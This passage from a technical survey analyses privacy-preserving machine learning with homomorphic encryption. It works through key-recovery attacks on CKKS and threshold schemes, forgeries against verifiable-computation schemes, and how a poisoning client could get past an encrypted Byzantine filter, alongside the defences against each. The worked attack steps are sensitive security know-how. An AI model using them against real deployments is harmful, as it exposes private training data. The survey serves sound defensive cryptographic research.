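| Client 3 | 3/2 | −2 | 448 |
| Client 4 | 4/3 | 3 | 403 |

The attacker sees only the factors and the shares. It combines the first two shares so that x drops out:

3 · 605 − 4 · 448 = 23

This leaves three times the first noise term minus four times the second, so the first noise term must have a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The first and third shares give 2 · 605 − 3 · 403 = 1, so the same noise term has a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 5 meets both conditions between −6 and 6. The attacker subtracts 5 from 605 and divides by 2 to get x = 300. Since the attacker knows the ciphertext, it can then solve for client 1's part of the key.

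Larger noise would only force the attacker to collect shares from more groups. In practice, several groups might decrypt the same average if a client drops out halfway and the others start again with a replacement.

Colin de Verdière and colleagues propose masking the shares with pseudorandom functions, presumably so that the masks cancel when a group adds its shares. Largillier and colleagues instead have the clients generate new keys in every round, which they say takes negligible time compared with training. In the example above, new keys would help only if a single group decrypted in each round. If a second group retries a failed decryption, the clients should first replace the keys and encrypt their updates again, or else use masked shares.

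### Solving for the key with a decrypted result

With CKKS, an attacker may not need any shares, because the result itself can reveal the key. Li and Micciancio described this attack in 2021. CKKS leaves the encryption error in the decrypted value, so for a ciphertext (b, a) the client obtains

d = b + a · s (mod q)

Anyone who has both the ciphertext and d can rearrange this into

a · s = d − b (mod q)

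The only unknown is the key s. In the toy example, the server computed the weighted sum (921, 614) and the client decrypted it to 219, or 21.9 after scaling. If the client tells the server this result, the server has

614 · s = 219 − 921 = 298 (mod 1000)

The solutions are 7 and 507, and since CKKS keys are small, the key must be 7. With real parameters, s is a polynomial with thousands of coefficients, but a full decrypted polynomial gives one equation per coefficient, so s can be found with linear algebra.

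The attack depends on the extra digits because the exact decrypted value reveals the error. If the client had rounded its answer to 22, the server would have had 614 · s = 299 with an unknown small error, the kind that protects a real key. Paillier adds no such error, so this attack doesn't apply to it.

The attack appears to break the repaired heartbeat protocol by Nguyen and colleagues, in which the client decrypts the masked weights after every batch and returns them in plaintext. The server then has both the ciphertext it sent and its decrypted value. If the client returns the numbers at full precision, a semi-honest server should be able to calculate the client's key and then decrypt the activation maps directly. Rounding the numbers or leaving out some of the slots would make this harder. There seems to be no published test of the attack on this protocol.

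### A stronger definition of security

IND-CPA doesn't rule out such attacks, because nobody decrypts anything in its game. IND-CPA-D adds a restricted form of decryption:

1. The challenger generates the keys and secretly picks a bit t.
2. The adversary submits pairs of messages (m₀, m₁) and receives an encryption of m_t for each pair.
3. It can have the challenger compute functions on these ciphertexts.
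4. It can ask for the decryption of any ciphertext obtained this way, provided that the same calculation on the m₀ messages and on the m₁ messages gives the same answer.
5. It guesses t.

The condition in step 4 stops the adversary from reading t directly from the result, so the adversary should learn nothing from a decryption that it couldn't have calculated itself. Basic CKKS fails this test. The adversary submits the pair (0, 0), requests the decryption, receives the encryption error, solves for the key, and decrypts everything else.

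Checri, Sirdey and colleagues found key-recovery attacks that extend to exact schemes such as BFV, after a few years in which cryptographers believed that only approximate schemes were at risk. An exact scheme rounds the error away, but if the error has grown too large, the rounding gives a wrong answer, from which the attacker learns something about the error. Checri and colleagues also warn that the threshold versions of BFV and CKKS are particularly exposed, because the participants routinely see decrypted results. *Unveiling the insecurity of threshold FHE based federated learning* (2025) continues this work and turns attacks on the abstract game into recovery of the actual key.

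### Smudging noise and what it costs

The standard remedy is smudging noise, a large random number that the key holder adds to a result before anyone else sees it. Suppose the encryption error is either −1 or 1, and the key holder adds a random whole number between −1,000 and 1,000. Someone who sees the total can almost never tell which error it contains, because nearly every total is equally likely with either error. In threshold HE, each client adds smudging noise to its own share.

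The noise has to be enormous to give a strong guarantee. Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González follow a recommendation from Checri and colleagues:

σ²_smudging = 2^λ · σ²_ciphertext

With the usual λ = 128, the standard deviation of the smudging noise is 2⁶⁴ (about 2 · 10¹⁹) times that of the noise already in the ciphertext. An average that was accurate to ten decimal places would be off by more than a billion. To keep the original accuracy, the clients have to make the scaling factor 64 bits longer, which also increases the modulus and the size of every ciphertext. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption* estimates that this can easily double the data sent. The larger noise also complicates the software, because it no longer fits into a processor's standard number format.

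Full smudging noise is practical for averaging. In the earlier paper, Morona-Mínguez and colleagues timed threshold CKKS with this noise on a model of 1.6 million parameters. One round of encryption, averaging and decryption took 3.9 seconds with 16 clients and 45 bits of precision, and 8.0 seconds with 32 clients and 60 bits. BFV took 8.7 seconds for the second task, and the two schemes had moduli of similar size. For averages, these results don't support Checri and colleagues' argument that smudging would ruin the precision of threshold CKKS and make BFV the better choice.

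Longer computations are harder to protect, because the noise in the ciphertext grows with every operation and the smudging noise has to grow with it. HE-OFT's theorem, for example, assumes far more smudging noise than its implementation adds.

The overhead arises partly because IND-CPA-D covers every computation that the parameters allow. The smudging noise must hide the ciphertext's error after any of these computations, even if the application only computes averages. A relaxed definition, application-aware IND-CPA-D, requires protection only for the computations that the application performs. Designers can then estimate the error for those computations and choose the smudging noise to match.

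This makes the guarantee depend on the server's honesty. Suppose the clients choose their noise for an average of ten updates, but the server adds one ciphertext to itself 1,000 times. The error in that ciphertext is then 1,000 times as large, and the smudging noise may no longer hide it. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues accept the relaxed definition because they assume that the clients and the server follow the protocol exactly. An assessor should check that any paper relying on this definition makes the same assumption.

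Several proposals from 2026 try to avoid large smudging noise. In the newer protocol by Morona-Mínguez and colleagues, each client encrypts under its own secret key, and the clients track the encryption errors so they can cancel them during decryption. The remaining noise is no larger than the ordinary encryption error, but the method works only for averages. *Threshold (T)FHE without smudging by means of correct threshold additive HE* (Bondarchuk, Sirdey and colleagues, 2026) builds on an additive scheme that decrypts correctly. *Threshold FHE with Short Decryption Shares without a Semi-trusted Server* (Okada and Takagi, 2026) aims for short decryption shares, which an earlier scheme achieved only with a partly trusted server.

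### Whether decrypted results reach an attacker

Researchers disagree about whether protocols such as pFedCKKS need IND-CPA-D. Saengtong and colleagues rely on IND-CPA because their server has only public keys and never receives a decrypted result. Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González agree that IND-CPA is enough against a server that sees only ciphertexts and public keys. They object that IND-CPA does not account for the clients, who see decrypted averages and may work with the server.

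This objection is strongest for threshold and multi-key HE. These schemes are meant to keep the full key from the clients, but every decryption gives the clients some information that could help them recover it. An IND-CPA proof alone therefore doesn't cover the main danger to a threshold protocol. In pFedCKKS, every client already has the key, so a dishonest client doesn't need to recover it.

But even in pFedCKKS, a decrypted result could reach the server by accident. Suppose the hospitals finish training and publish the last average as their model. The server still has the ciphertext of that average, and anyone can download the decrypted version. With the settings that Saengtong and colleagues recommend, the scaling factor is about 2²⁶. By a rough calculation, weights stored as ordinary 32-bit numbers are precise enough to preserve the CKKS error at that scale. One of their models fills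 about 1,600 ciphertexts, which gives the server far more equations than it needs to calculate the shared key. It could then decrypt every update it had stored during training.

The recommended smudging noise wouldn't work here because it would be vastly larger than the scaling factor and would destroy the weights. The hospitals could instead round the weights coarsely before publishing them, or train the model a little further in plaintext so that it no longer equals the decrypted average. Either would remove the exact equation, though neither comes with a proof of security.

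The same problem arises in CURE if the client decrypts the server's trained layers and returns them for use. A protocol can rely on IND-CPA alone only if it specifies what happens to every decrypted value for as long as anyone keeps the ciphertexts.

### Learning the key from a client's reactions

A dishonest server may be able to find the key by observing how the client reacts to specially made ciphertexts, without seeing any decrypted value. Earlier reaction attacks mostly targeted exact schemes and often sent many slight variations of the same ciphertext, which a careful client could notice. *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (Bian, Choe and colleagues, 2026) recovers a CKKS key with ciphertexts that all look fresh and unrelated.

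The attack needs a client that checks its decrypted results. Suppose the client expects all numbers to lie between −1 and 1, and asks the server to repeat the calculation if any doesn't. The server then learns one bit per ciphertext, namely whether the client accepted the result.

The server first makes an encryption of the key. A CKKS public key (b, a) satisfies b + a · s = e, so it is itself an encryption of zero. Adding the scaling factor Δ to the second half gives (b, a + Δ), which decrypts to

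b + (a + Δ) · s = Δ · s + e

For the toy key 7, a possible public key is (754, 321). Adding 10 to the second half gives (754, 331), which decrypts to 71, or 7.1 after scaling. The server can't read this value, but it now has a valid encryption of the secret key.

A real key is a polynomial with N coefficients, each usually −1, 0 or 1. The server tests them one at a time:

1. It applies a standard operation called coefficient-to-slot, which moves the coefficients of the encrypted key into separate slots.
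2. It multiplies one slot by 4 and all the others by 0.
3. It adds a fresh encryption of zero, so that the ciphertext looks new, and sends it to the client.
4. If the client rejects the result, the coefficient isn't zero. The server then sends a second ciphertext, in which it has subtracted 4 from the same slot.

| Key coefficient | Value in the first query | Reaction | Value in the second query | Reaction |
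|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Accepts | Not needed | – |
| 1 | 4 | Rejects | 0 | Accepts |
| −1 | −4 | Rejects | −8 | Rejects |

The server makes one query for each of the N coefficients and a second for each coefficient that isn't zero, so it never needs more than 2N queries. No method that yields only one bit per query could do much better, since a key whose coefficients each have three equally likely values contains about 1.58 · N bits of information.

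Some keys have very few nonzero coefficients, which makes the attack much faster. The server can test many slots at once and, if the client rejects the result, split the group in half and test each half. Once it knows where the nonzero coefficients are, it can calculate their signs from the public key without further queries.

Bian and colleagues tested the attack on Lattigo, an open-source HE library, with a program acting as the client. The attack recovered the complete key in every run.

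| Ring size N | Nonzero coefficients | Queries | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | About two thirds | 6,832 | 30 seconds |
| 16,384 | About two thirds | 27,313 | 8.4 minutes |
| 65,536 | About two thirds | 109,232 | 142 minutes |
| 65,536 | 128 | 1,801 | About 25 minutes to find the signs |

For this attack, the server needs the public encryption key and enough rotation keys for the coefficient-to-slot step. Clients normally publish these rotation keys when the server has to bootstrap, so CURE's server would have them. A server that only averages updates doesn't need the rotation keys, and a client can block the attack by withholding them.

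### Which reactions a training client shows

In training, several ordinary behaviours could provide the signal:

- The client aborts the run or reports an error when decrypted activations or class scores are out of range.
- It asks the server to resend or recompute a result.
- It skips a batch, or stays out of the next round of federated learning.
- It stops early, goes back to an earlier version of the model, or tells the server to lower the learning rate because the loss has jumped.

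The server only needs to be able to link the client's behaviour to the ciphertext it sent that client. Even if gradients are encrypted, failing to send one reveals whether the client accepted the result. A client that sends plaintext values computed from the result reveals more than one bit. In the repaired heartbeat protocol, a dishonest server could send the encrypted key in place of the masked weights, and the client would decrypt it and return the key.

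A client that repeats requests without limit is especially vulnerable, because the server can use each resent result as another query. Without resends, the attack can't go faster than the training. A CURE client that trains on 60,000 images in batches of 60 decrypts 10,000 outputs in ten epochs. That is enough to find a key with 128 nonzero coefficients, but not an ordinary key at N = 65,536. Federated averaging over 20 rounds gives the server only about 20 reactions if each client reacts once per round.

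The server can also hide a query in normal training by adding the test value to a correctly computed result. If the key coefficient is zero, the client receives a correct result and training continues normally.

Smudging noise doesn't help against this attack. The test value is 4 and the client's limit is 1, so the noise would have to be at least 3 to hide the difference. The client would then reject honest results too. A proof of IND-CPA-D security doesn't cover the attack either, because that definition allows decryption only of honestly computed ciphertexts.

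Bian and colleagues consider it most practical for the client to respond the same way whether or not a result passes its check. A CURE client could keep sending encrypted gradients for the planned number of epochs and discard a bad model at the end. This wastes computation and conflicts with the advice to watch the loss for signs of sabotage, because the client can still watch the loss but can't react in a way the server would notice.

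If the client has to react, it can generate a new key after a limited number of reactions. That number must be well below N, because each known coefficient makes the rest of the key easier to calculate. The client can also watch for unusually many rejections. With an ordinary key, it would reject about 60% of the attacker's queries, far more than it should reject from an honest server.

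## Choosing protection against a dishonest server

A client that reacts to strange results may reveal its key to a dishonest server, but if it never reacts, the server can spoil the model unhindered. Rejecting bad ciphertexts before decrypting them would be safer, but the HE-OFT paper proves that clients sharing a key can't do this by examining the ciphertext alone.

### Why clients can't recognise a substituted ciphertext

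A malicious HE-OFT server could submit a row of the encrypted shared head in place of a label, and the quorum would convert it to an accomplice's key. With four classes, the whole head fits into one ciphertext, so a single request can leak it. Proposition 1 of Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü explains why the honest clients would help. It has three premises:

1. An honest client uses some efficient procedure to decide whether to contribute its decryption share for a ciphertext that the server presents.
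2. Nothing else the client has seen depends on the message inside that ciphertext.
3. The encryption is IND-CPA secure even against an adversary who holds t − 1 shares of the key, where t is the size of the quorum and at least 2.

Suppose the client agreed to decrypt labels more often than rows of the head. An adversary with one share could then submit a label and a row as its two messages in the IND-CPA game, run the client's procedure on the challenge, and guess from the decision. That would contradict the third premise. For any two messages m₀ and m₁, therefore,

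|Pr[client agrees to decrypt Enc(m₀)] − Pr[client agrees to decrypt Enc(m₁)]| ≤ a negligible amount

An honest client must agree when the server presents a correct label, because otherwise nobody would get an answer. It will therefore agree almost exactly as often when the server presents something else.

Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü conclude that no protocol in which clients decrypt what the server presents can realise their ideal functionality against a malicious server. This conclusion depends on premises that hold for threshold HE without further checks, including threshold averaging, where the server could present one hospital's update in place of the average. The premises don't hold for CURE or pFedCKKS, because clients there have the whole key. Those clients can decrypt and inspect a result, but they rarely know what the correct result would be.

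Given the second premise, a threshold client needs evidence of where the ciphertext came from, such as the inputs to the server's computation or a proof from the server.

### Repeating the computation

A client that has the server's inputs can check the server's result by redoing the computation and comparing the results bit for bit. This requires no new cryptography, but every step must be deterministic. HE-OFT meets this condition when it answers queries, because the server restores levels by bootstrapping. If the clients refreshed the ciphertexts jointly instead, they would introduce fresh randomness and add 510 MiB of traffic per query.

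The checker needs the encrypted head, the encrypted query and the evaluation keys. With a quorum of ten, sending the 7.5 MiB query to the nine other clients would add 67.5 MiB to the usual 13.5 MiB and show them who is asking. Each checker would also need as much time as the server, which takes 1,713 seconds on one processor core for 100 classes. Random spot checks aren't enough, since one unchecked request can leak the head. Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü propose this check but haven't added it to HE-OFT.

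Averaging takes much less computation to repeat because the server mostly adds ciphertexts. Each HE-OFT client uploads 12 to 44 MiB once for training, so in a group of ten, a client checking the server's work would download 108 to 396 MiB from the other nine. In CURE, the client outsources work that it lacks the resources to do, so it could not check the server by repeating all of that work.

### Hidden test values and how to forge them

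A client can check the server's work with less effort by mixing in test values whose correct results it already knows. *Verifiable Encodings for Secure Homomorphic Analytics* (Chatel, Knabenhans and colleagues, 2022) describes Veritas, a system that hides such values among the client's data. In its replication encoding, half the slots of a ciphertext hold test values and the other half hold copies of the real message, in an order only the client knows. The client accepts the result if the test values give the correct results and the copies all give the same result.

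Cheon and Jang (2025), in *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption*, put the overhead of Veritas at anything from a factor of 1 to a two-digit factor. They also show that a server can forge results without knowing where the test values are, because it can compute their positions under encryption. Suppose the client asks for f(x) = 2x and the server wants to return g(x) = 3x:

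| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's input | 3 (test) | 5 | 5 | 8 (test) |
| Correct result, f | 6 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Server's preferred result, g | 9 | 15 | 15 | 24 |
| Encrypted mask | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Forged result | 6 | 15 | 15 | 16 |

To make the mask, the server compares the slots with one another under encryption and marks every value that occurs more than once. It then computes

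forged result = (1 − mask) · f + mask · g

The client finds the expected 6 and 16, sees that the two copies agree, and accepts 15 as the answer. The forgery always succeeds if the server can bootstrap, even though the server never reads the mask.

Veritas also offers a polynomial encoding, which places the message m and a test value v on a line. The line passes through m at Y = 0 and through v at a secret point Y = α. The server computes with the whole line and returns a polynomial F. The client checks that F(α) = f(v) and takes F(0) as the answer. A server that wants the client to accept a different polynomial G instead returns

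H(Y) = G(Y) + (F(Y) − G(Y)) · Y^φ(t)

Here t is the modulus of the messages, and φ(t) is the number of positive integers up to t that share no factor with it. At Y = 0 the second term vanishes, so the client reads G(0). At Y = α, the power α^φ(t) equals 1 modulo t, so H(α) = F(α) and the check passes. With t = 7 and α = 3, for instance, 3⁶ = 729, which is one more than a multiple of 7. The server can do this without knowing α, but it needs a helper protocol from Veritas in which the client keeps the degree of the polynomial low.

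The third scheme that Cheon and Jang attack, vADDG, evaluates a keyed pseudorandom function under encryption. For 105 inputs, the client sends 1,165 ciphertexts in random order, made up of 11 copies of each input and 10 test values. These numbers were meant to give 80-bit security, so a forgery should succeed about once in 2⁸⁰ attempts. The scheme also limits the server to one level of bootstrapping, which is too little for the comparisons used in the attack on Veritas.

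The attack needs only that one level. The server picks a random function that gives 1 for one in 32 possible inputs and 0 for the rest, and adds its output to each encrypted input before continuing. Copies of the same input change together, so they still agree. The forgery succeeds if the function gives 0 for all ten test values and 1 for at least one of the 105 real inputs:

(31/32)¹⁰ · (1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁵) ≈ 0.728 · 0.964 ≈ 0.702

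This success rate of 70.2% corresponds to about half a bit of security. Even a cruder function that outputs 1 for half of all inputs would succeed about once in 1,024 attempts, which is 10 bits. To restore 80 bits of security against the one-in-32 function, the client would need about 1,750 test values instead of ten.

Encrypting under several secret keys stops the server from comparing slots in the replication encoding, but an attack like the one on vADDG still works with probability of at least

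1 / (e · (1 + n/2))

for n slots. With 64 slots this is about 1%, which might deter a server that fears exposure but not one that is willing to risk it. Veritas is also a poor fit for training. Chatel and colleagues built it for exact integer schemes, not CKKS, and a server that trains several layers usually needs bootstrapping, which gives it the power to forge results.

### Authentication tags

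A message authentication code is a tag that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A homomorphic version lets the server compute on the tags as well as the messages. In a simple version for sums, the client gives each message m the tag k · m + r, where k is a fixed secret number and r is a new secret number for each message. The server adds the tags along with the messages, and the client checks the total using k and the sum of the r values. To add 10 to the hidden total undetected, the server would have to add 10k to the tag, but it doesn't know k.

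Longer computations are harder to protect. Viand and colleagues found that existing constructions either allow at most one multiplication, give no clear way to handle the maintenance steps of modern HE, or encrypt the tag together with the message. Early schemes that encrypted the two together either took as much work to verify as to compute or limited the depth of the computation. Viand and colleagues considered the scheme by Chatel and colleagues the first to overcome both problems, but Cheon and Jang later carried out a forgery attack on this approach.

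Tags are also poorly suited to collaborative training because only someone with the tag key can authenticate new inputs. CURE's server, for example, couldn't supply its own starting weights. In federated averaging, the clients would have to share the tag key, and any one client colluding with the server could give it the key.

### Proofs of correct evaluation

The server can instead attach a short zero-knowledge proof that it obtained its output by applying the agreed function to the agreed ciphertexts. *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) points out that anyone can verify such a proof before decryption. The client can therefore respond to the reaction attack that Bian and colleagues describe by rejecting any ciphertext that lacks a valid proof, without decrypting it. The rejection reveals nothing about the key because the server could have checked the proof itself. HE-OFT's quorum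 could use the same kind of proof without receiving the encrypted head or learning who sent the query.

Viand and colleagues therefore define verifiable HE to be secure against an adversary who can obtain decryptions before the challenge. CKKS complicates the definition because it guarantees only approximately correct results.

The proof must also show that the server used the right inputs. In CURE, each batch must start from the weights the previous batch produced and use the samples the client uploaded. Otherwise, the server could produce a valid proof of an update to weights it chose itself.

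Proving takes a lot of computation because steps such as rescaling and bootstrapping involve rounding and changes of modulus, which general proof systems handle poorly. *Verifiable Computation for Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Schemes* (CRYPTO 2025) works directly on CKKS polynomials and covers rescaling and key switching with little overhead. Even so, proving a computation of about a million gates has recently taken 2.27 hours with the Phalanx protocol and 9.26 hours with Blind Fractal. *Laminate* (Peshawaria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes making verification faster than local computation as an unsolved challenge for encrypted data in general.

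In one experiment, a client could verify the encrypted evaluation of a small three-layer network, with more than 100 ciphertexts, in under a second. Training requires far more verification, because every batch needs a forward pass, a backward pass and an update. If a CURE server trained for 10,000 batches and each proof took only a minute, the proofs alone would take about a week. Kanpak, Shabbir and colleagues cite this kind of overhead as a reason to assume a semi-honest server.

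Vertical federated learning may be an easier case. A passive party multiplies encrypted output gradients by numbers it knows and adds the results. *Succinctly Verifiable Computation over Additively-Homomorphically Encrypted Data* (2026) gives a proof system for this type of calculation, in which the party commits to its private numbers beforehand. The third party could then refuse to decrypt a batch gradient without a valid proof. But the proof would also have to show that the party computed its derivatives from its real features and weights. Otherwise, an attacker could commit to false derivatives and still apply a target example's gradient to an example containing a trigger.

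### Proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training shows that a finished model was trained as claimed. *ZKBoost* (2026), which covers the decision-tree method XGBoost, gives a typical definition. The prover commits to a dataset D and a model M, then proves that M = Train(D) without revealing anything beyond the commitments. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to language models. Its proof fails if the trainer uses a sample that the rules exclude, skips or reorders updates, or changes settings such as the learning rate.

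This would catch a trainer that reverses or drops gradients, but the prover must know the data and the model in plaintext. CURE's server knows neither the labels nor the trained weights, so it would need a proof about ciphertexts instead. Clients in federated learning could more easily prove that they trained as agreed, since each knows its own data.

Even a valid proof does not show that the data are genuine, because a client could mislabel its examples, commit to them, and still produce a valid proof. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly assumes that the provider does not forge the committed dataset, and notes that earlier work assumes the same.

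The exact guarantee of a proof of training is also worth checking. The proof in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) guarantees that a language model's committed weights achieve the claimed score on public text, so a model with a backdoor could pass if that text doesn't contain the trigger.

According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), researchers are only beginning to formalise and prototype such proofs, and early measurements show which parts of training take the most work to prove. One obstacle is that training uses rounded floating-point numbers, whereas most proof systems require exact arithmetic. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) extends a standard building block so that it can prove that a sum is approximately correct. An assessor should check how much error such a proof allows, because an attacker can exploit that tolerance.

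### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that protects a running program even from the machine's operating system. It can issue an attestation, a certificate that a particular program produced a given output. Attackers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such hardware, but according to Viand and colleagues, its integrity protections have mostly held.

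HE keeps the data encrypted, so the hardware only has to run the right program. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2025), a conference talk, presents Argos, a platform that keeps all secrets out of the processor and its memory, so side channels have none to reveal.

In Viand and colleagues' 2023 comparison, trusted hardware was the only approach that supported approximate schemes such as CKKS, and it required few changes to the HE software. Its main drawback is that ciphertexts and evaluation keys are large, while the hardware's protected memory is often small. Clients also have to trust the manufacturer. The Argos talk mentions private database lookups and private set intersection as applications, but not training. A training program would need to check that it starts from the latest weights, because an attestation shows only which program ran.

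### EIFL: checking the average after removing the masks

Liao, Li and Wang (2026), in *EIFL*, aim to hide the global model from an untrusted federated learning server and to detect whether the server has altered it. They use random masks and ordinary AES encryption instead of HE:

1. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each client also adds a mask of its own.
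2. The server adds up the masked updates and broadcasts the sum. The pairwise masks cancel, but the clients' own masks still hide the total.
3. Each client hashes this sum and uses the hash to generate a random vector V, which is the same for everyone. It sends the inner product of V and its own update, masked and signed.
4. The clients exchange the information needed to remove the masks. AES encryption lets the server forward this information without reading it.
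5. Each client removes the masks to obtain the total g, and accepts it if V · g equals the sum of the clients' inner products.

Suppose two clients have the updates (1, 2) and (3, 1), so the correct total is (4, 3). If V is (5, 2), the inner products are 9 and 17. They add up to 26, which is also V · (4, 3). If the server adds 1 to the first weight of the total, the hash changes, and V becomes, say, (3, 7). The clients' inner products are then 17 and 16, which add up to 33, but V · (5, 3) is 36, so the clients reject the total.

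Earlier schemes relied on a vector that the clients had to keep secret from the server. EIFL does not need to keep V secret, because V depends on the sum that the server has already sent.

The server can forge a result with less work than the search through all possible vectors that Liao and colleagues say is necessary. It can try altered sums privately and calculate V for each one. If it changes a single weight, the altered sum passes when the matching entry of V is zero. With entries of l bits, finding such a sum takes about 2ˡ attempts, however large the model is. At 128 bits, this is infeasible. At 24 bits, roughly the length that the reported traffic implies for the masked weights, it takes about 17 million attempts, which an ordinary computer can manage. An assessor should therefore check the length of V's entries in the code.

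The masks also need checking for reuse. In the scheme as described, each client masks its inner product and its update with random numbers from the same seeds. If the generator restarts each time and no client drops out, the server can cancel the mask by subtracting the first masked weight from the masked inner product, which leaves one equation in that client's weights. This is far too little to recover an update, but separate masks would prevent the leak.

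EIFL assumes that clients are semi-honest and don't collude with the server. Every client learns the global model, so a single colluding client could reveal it to the server. The integrity guarantee covers only the clients that the server reports as still online. A dishonest server could therefore exclude a hospital's update by reporting that the hospital had dropped out, provided enough other clients remained.

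The measured overhead is small. With 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, each client needed about 8.8 seconds of computation per round on top of training. Of this, verification took 166 milliseconds and hiding the global model took about 4 milliseconds. Hiding the model with VCD-FL, an earlier scheme with similar aims, took 31 seconds. Verification added 7.8 KB to about 937 KB of traffic per client, and those 7.8 KB don't grow with the size of the model.

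Liao and colleagues tested accuracy on a network with 1.2 million parameters. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.8% on Fashion MNIST, from 79.0% to 78.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.1% to 97.4% on Federated EMNIST, mainly because EIFL rounds weights to 16 bits. This network has 12 times as many parameters as the one in their largest timing test, and masking time grows with model size, so a round would probably take each client around 100 seconds.

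Clients that average under HE could use a similar inner-product check. With CKKS they would have to accept small differences, so the server could make small changes undetected. They would also check after decryption, so a rejection could still help the server find the key.

### Which protection stops which attack

A protocol may need more than one protection. For example, a proof of correct evaluation doesn't stop an attacker from calculating the key from an honestly computed CKKS result.

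| Attack | Protection that stops it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Server shifts, scales, reverses, drops or replays gradients | Proof of correct evaluation, or attested hardware | Covers every batch and starts from the latest weights |
| Server replaces its layers with its own design | Proof of correct evaluation, or attested hardware | Ties the weights to the agreed starting weights |
| Passive party edits or copies an encrypted gradient | Proof of correct evaluation | Also covers the party's derivatives |
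| Server returns a false average | Repeating the sum, or EIFL's check | Checkers receive all uploads; in EIFL, V has long entries |
| Server leaves out a client's update | Repeating the sum | Clients agree on who took part |
| Server submits the wrong ciphertext for joint decryption | Repeating the computation, or proof of correct evaluation | Honest clients check every request before contributing a share |
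| Server learns the key from a client's reactions | Proof of correct evaluation, or identical responses to all results | Client verifies the proof before decrypting |
| Attacker solves for the key with a decrypted CKKS result | Smudging noise | Noise is large enough for the computation performed |
| Server isolates one update in multi-key HE | Encrypting under the sum of the public keys, or masking the ciphertexts | Clients confirm which ciphertext they are decrypting |
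| Attacker combines decryption shares from different groups | Masked shares, or new keys | Clients replace the keys before a second group decrypts |
| Server gets the shared key from a client | Threshold HE | Fewer than t clients collude |

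## Filtering poisoned client updates that the server cannot read

Proof that the server averaged correctly doesn't protect the model from a harmful update. A client can train on mislabelled examples, plant a trigger in its data or invent an update, then send the server a valid encryption of the result. Unlike the passive party in gradient replacement, it doesn't have to tamper with anyone's ciphertext.

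Without encryption, the server can look for updates that differ sharply from the rest. Suppose three hospitals send the updates (1, 2), (2, 1) and (−8, −9). The last one would drag the average to about (−1.7, −2), and a server that compares the three can discard it. Encryption makes all three look random. IND-CPA security, which protects the honest hospitals' updates, also means that no efficient test on the ciphertexts can pick out the harmful one.

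The usual defences can run on ciphertexts, but only slowly. Krum discards the updates that lie furthest from the rest, and trimmed mean sorts the updates and drops the extremes. Sorting under HE takes a lot of computation, and more with each added client. These defences also work only if most clients are honest, and they may reject a hospital's update just because its patients are unusual.

They compare several clients' versions of the same model, which suits federated learning. A split-learning server with a single client has nothing to compare.

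### Scoring each update under encryption

*Robust Federated Learning via Byzantine Filtering over Encrypted Updates* (Bendoukha, Boudguiga and colleagues, 2026) avoids sorting by having the server evaluate each update separately. "Byzantine" clients are ones that may behave in any way. The filter adapts property inference, an attack that works out general facts about the training data from a model's weights, to detect whether a client misbehaved.

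The server builds the filter in advance from public data or data it has generated. It trains a model many times from different starting points. At each epoch, it computes an honest next step and a poisoned one, and stores both with labels. It then finds the layer where the two kinds of step differ most clearly, and trains a support vector machine, a simple classifier, to separate them.

The clients share the key under threshold CKKS. In each round, the server does the following for every client, entirely on ciphertexts:

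1. It subtracts the client's version of the chosen layer from the previous global model's version.
2. It multiplies the difference by a known matrix, which compresses it to 8 numbers, or 64 for one type of attack.
3. It applies the classifier to get a score, which is positive for updates that look honest.
4. It converts the score into a weight P between 0 and 1, using a polynomial that imitates a smooth step.
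5. It multiplies the client's whole update by P.

The server then averages the scaled updates and divides by the average weight, S. The clients jointly decrypt only the resulting model. Nobody sees a score or a weight, so nobody learns which clients the filter rejected.

| Attack | Data | F1 score | Time per aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Traffic signs | 90.3% | 8.3 s |
| Reversed gradients | CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.1% | 8.4 s |
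| Flipped labels | Income records | 91.5% | 26.1 s |
| Shuffled labels | Handwritten characters | 89.2% | 9.0 s |

The F1 score is high only if the filter catches most poisoned updates and rarely flags honest ones. A score of 90% corresponds to roughly one mistake in ten.

The paper's introduction gives 3 to 7 seconds per aggregation, which doesn't match its measurements. The measured totals also seem to count the filter once, although it has to run for every client, so a server with ten clients would need ten processors or much more time. Bootstrapping the global model takes another 23 to 33 seconds, but the server can do this while the clients are training. By a rough count, the whole calculation needs about 15 successive multiplications, but the encryption parameters for most of these tests allow 11, so the server would also have to bootstrap partway through.

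In the main experiments, five of ten clients were attackers. The backdoor worked on nearly every triggered traffic sign without the filter, but its success rate stayed below 25% with the filter. Accuracy with the filter was about 5% below that of a model trained without attackers, and about 10% below when the attackers shuffled labels instead. These are good results, since Krum and trimmed mean can't handle a group in which half the clients are hostile. The filter also worked on updates with differential privacy at ε = 1, but not at ε = 0.1, where the noise and clipping hid the difference between honest and poisoned updates.

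### How a client could get past the filter

The filter reduces an attacker's influence without removing it. Suppose three clients of equal size send the values 0.4, 0.6 and 5 for one weight of the model, and the filter gives them weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The filtered average is

(0.9 · 0.4 + 0.9 · 0.6 + 0.1 · 5) / 1.9 ≈ 0.74

This is much closer to the honest average of 0.5 than the unfiltered 2.0. But if the attacker sends 50 instead of 5, the result is 3.1. The filter examines only one layer, so an attacker can exaggerate the others without changing its own score. Bendoukha and colleagues prove that training converges if the size of every update is limited, and suggest that the server could enforce the limit by clipping. Their algorithm doesn't include this step, which would take further work under encryption.

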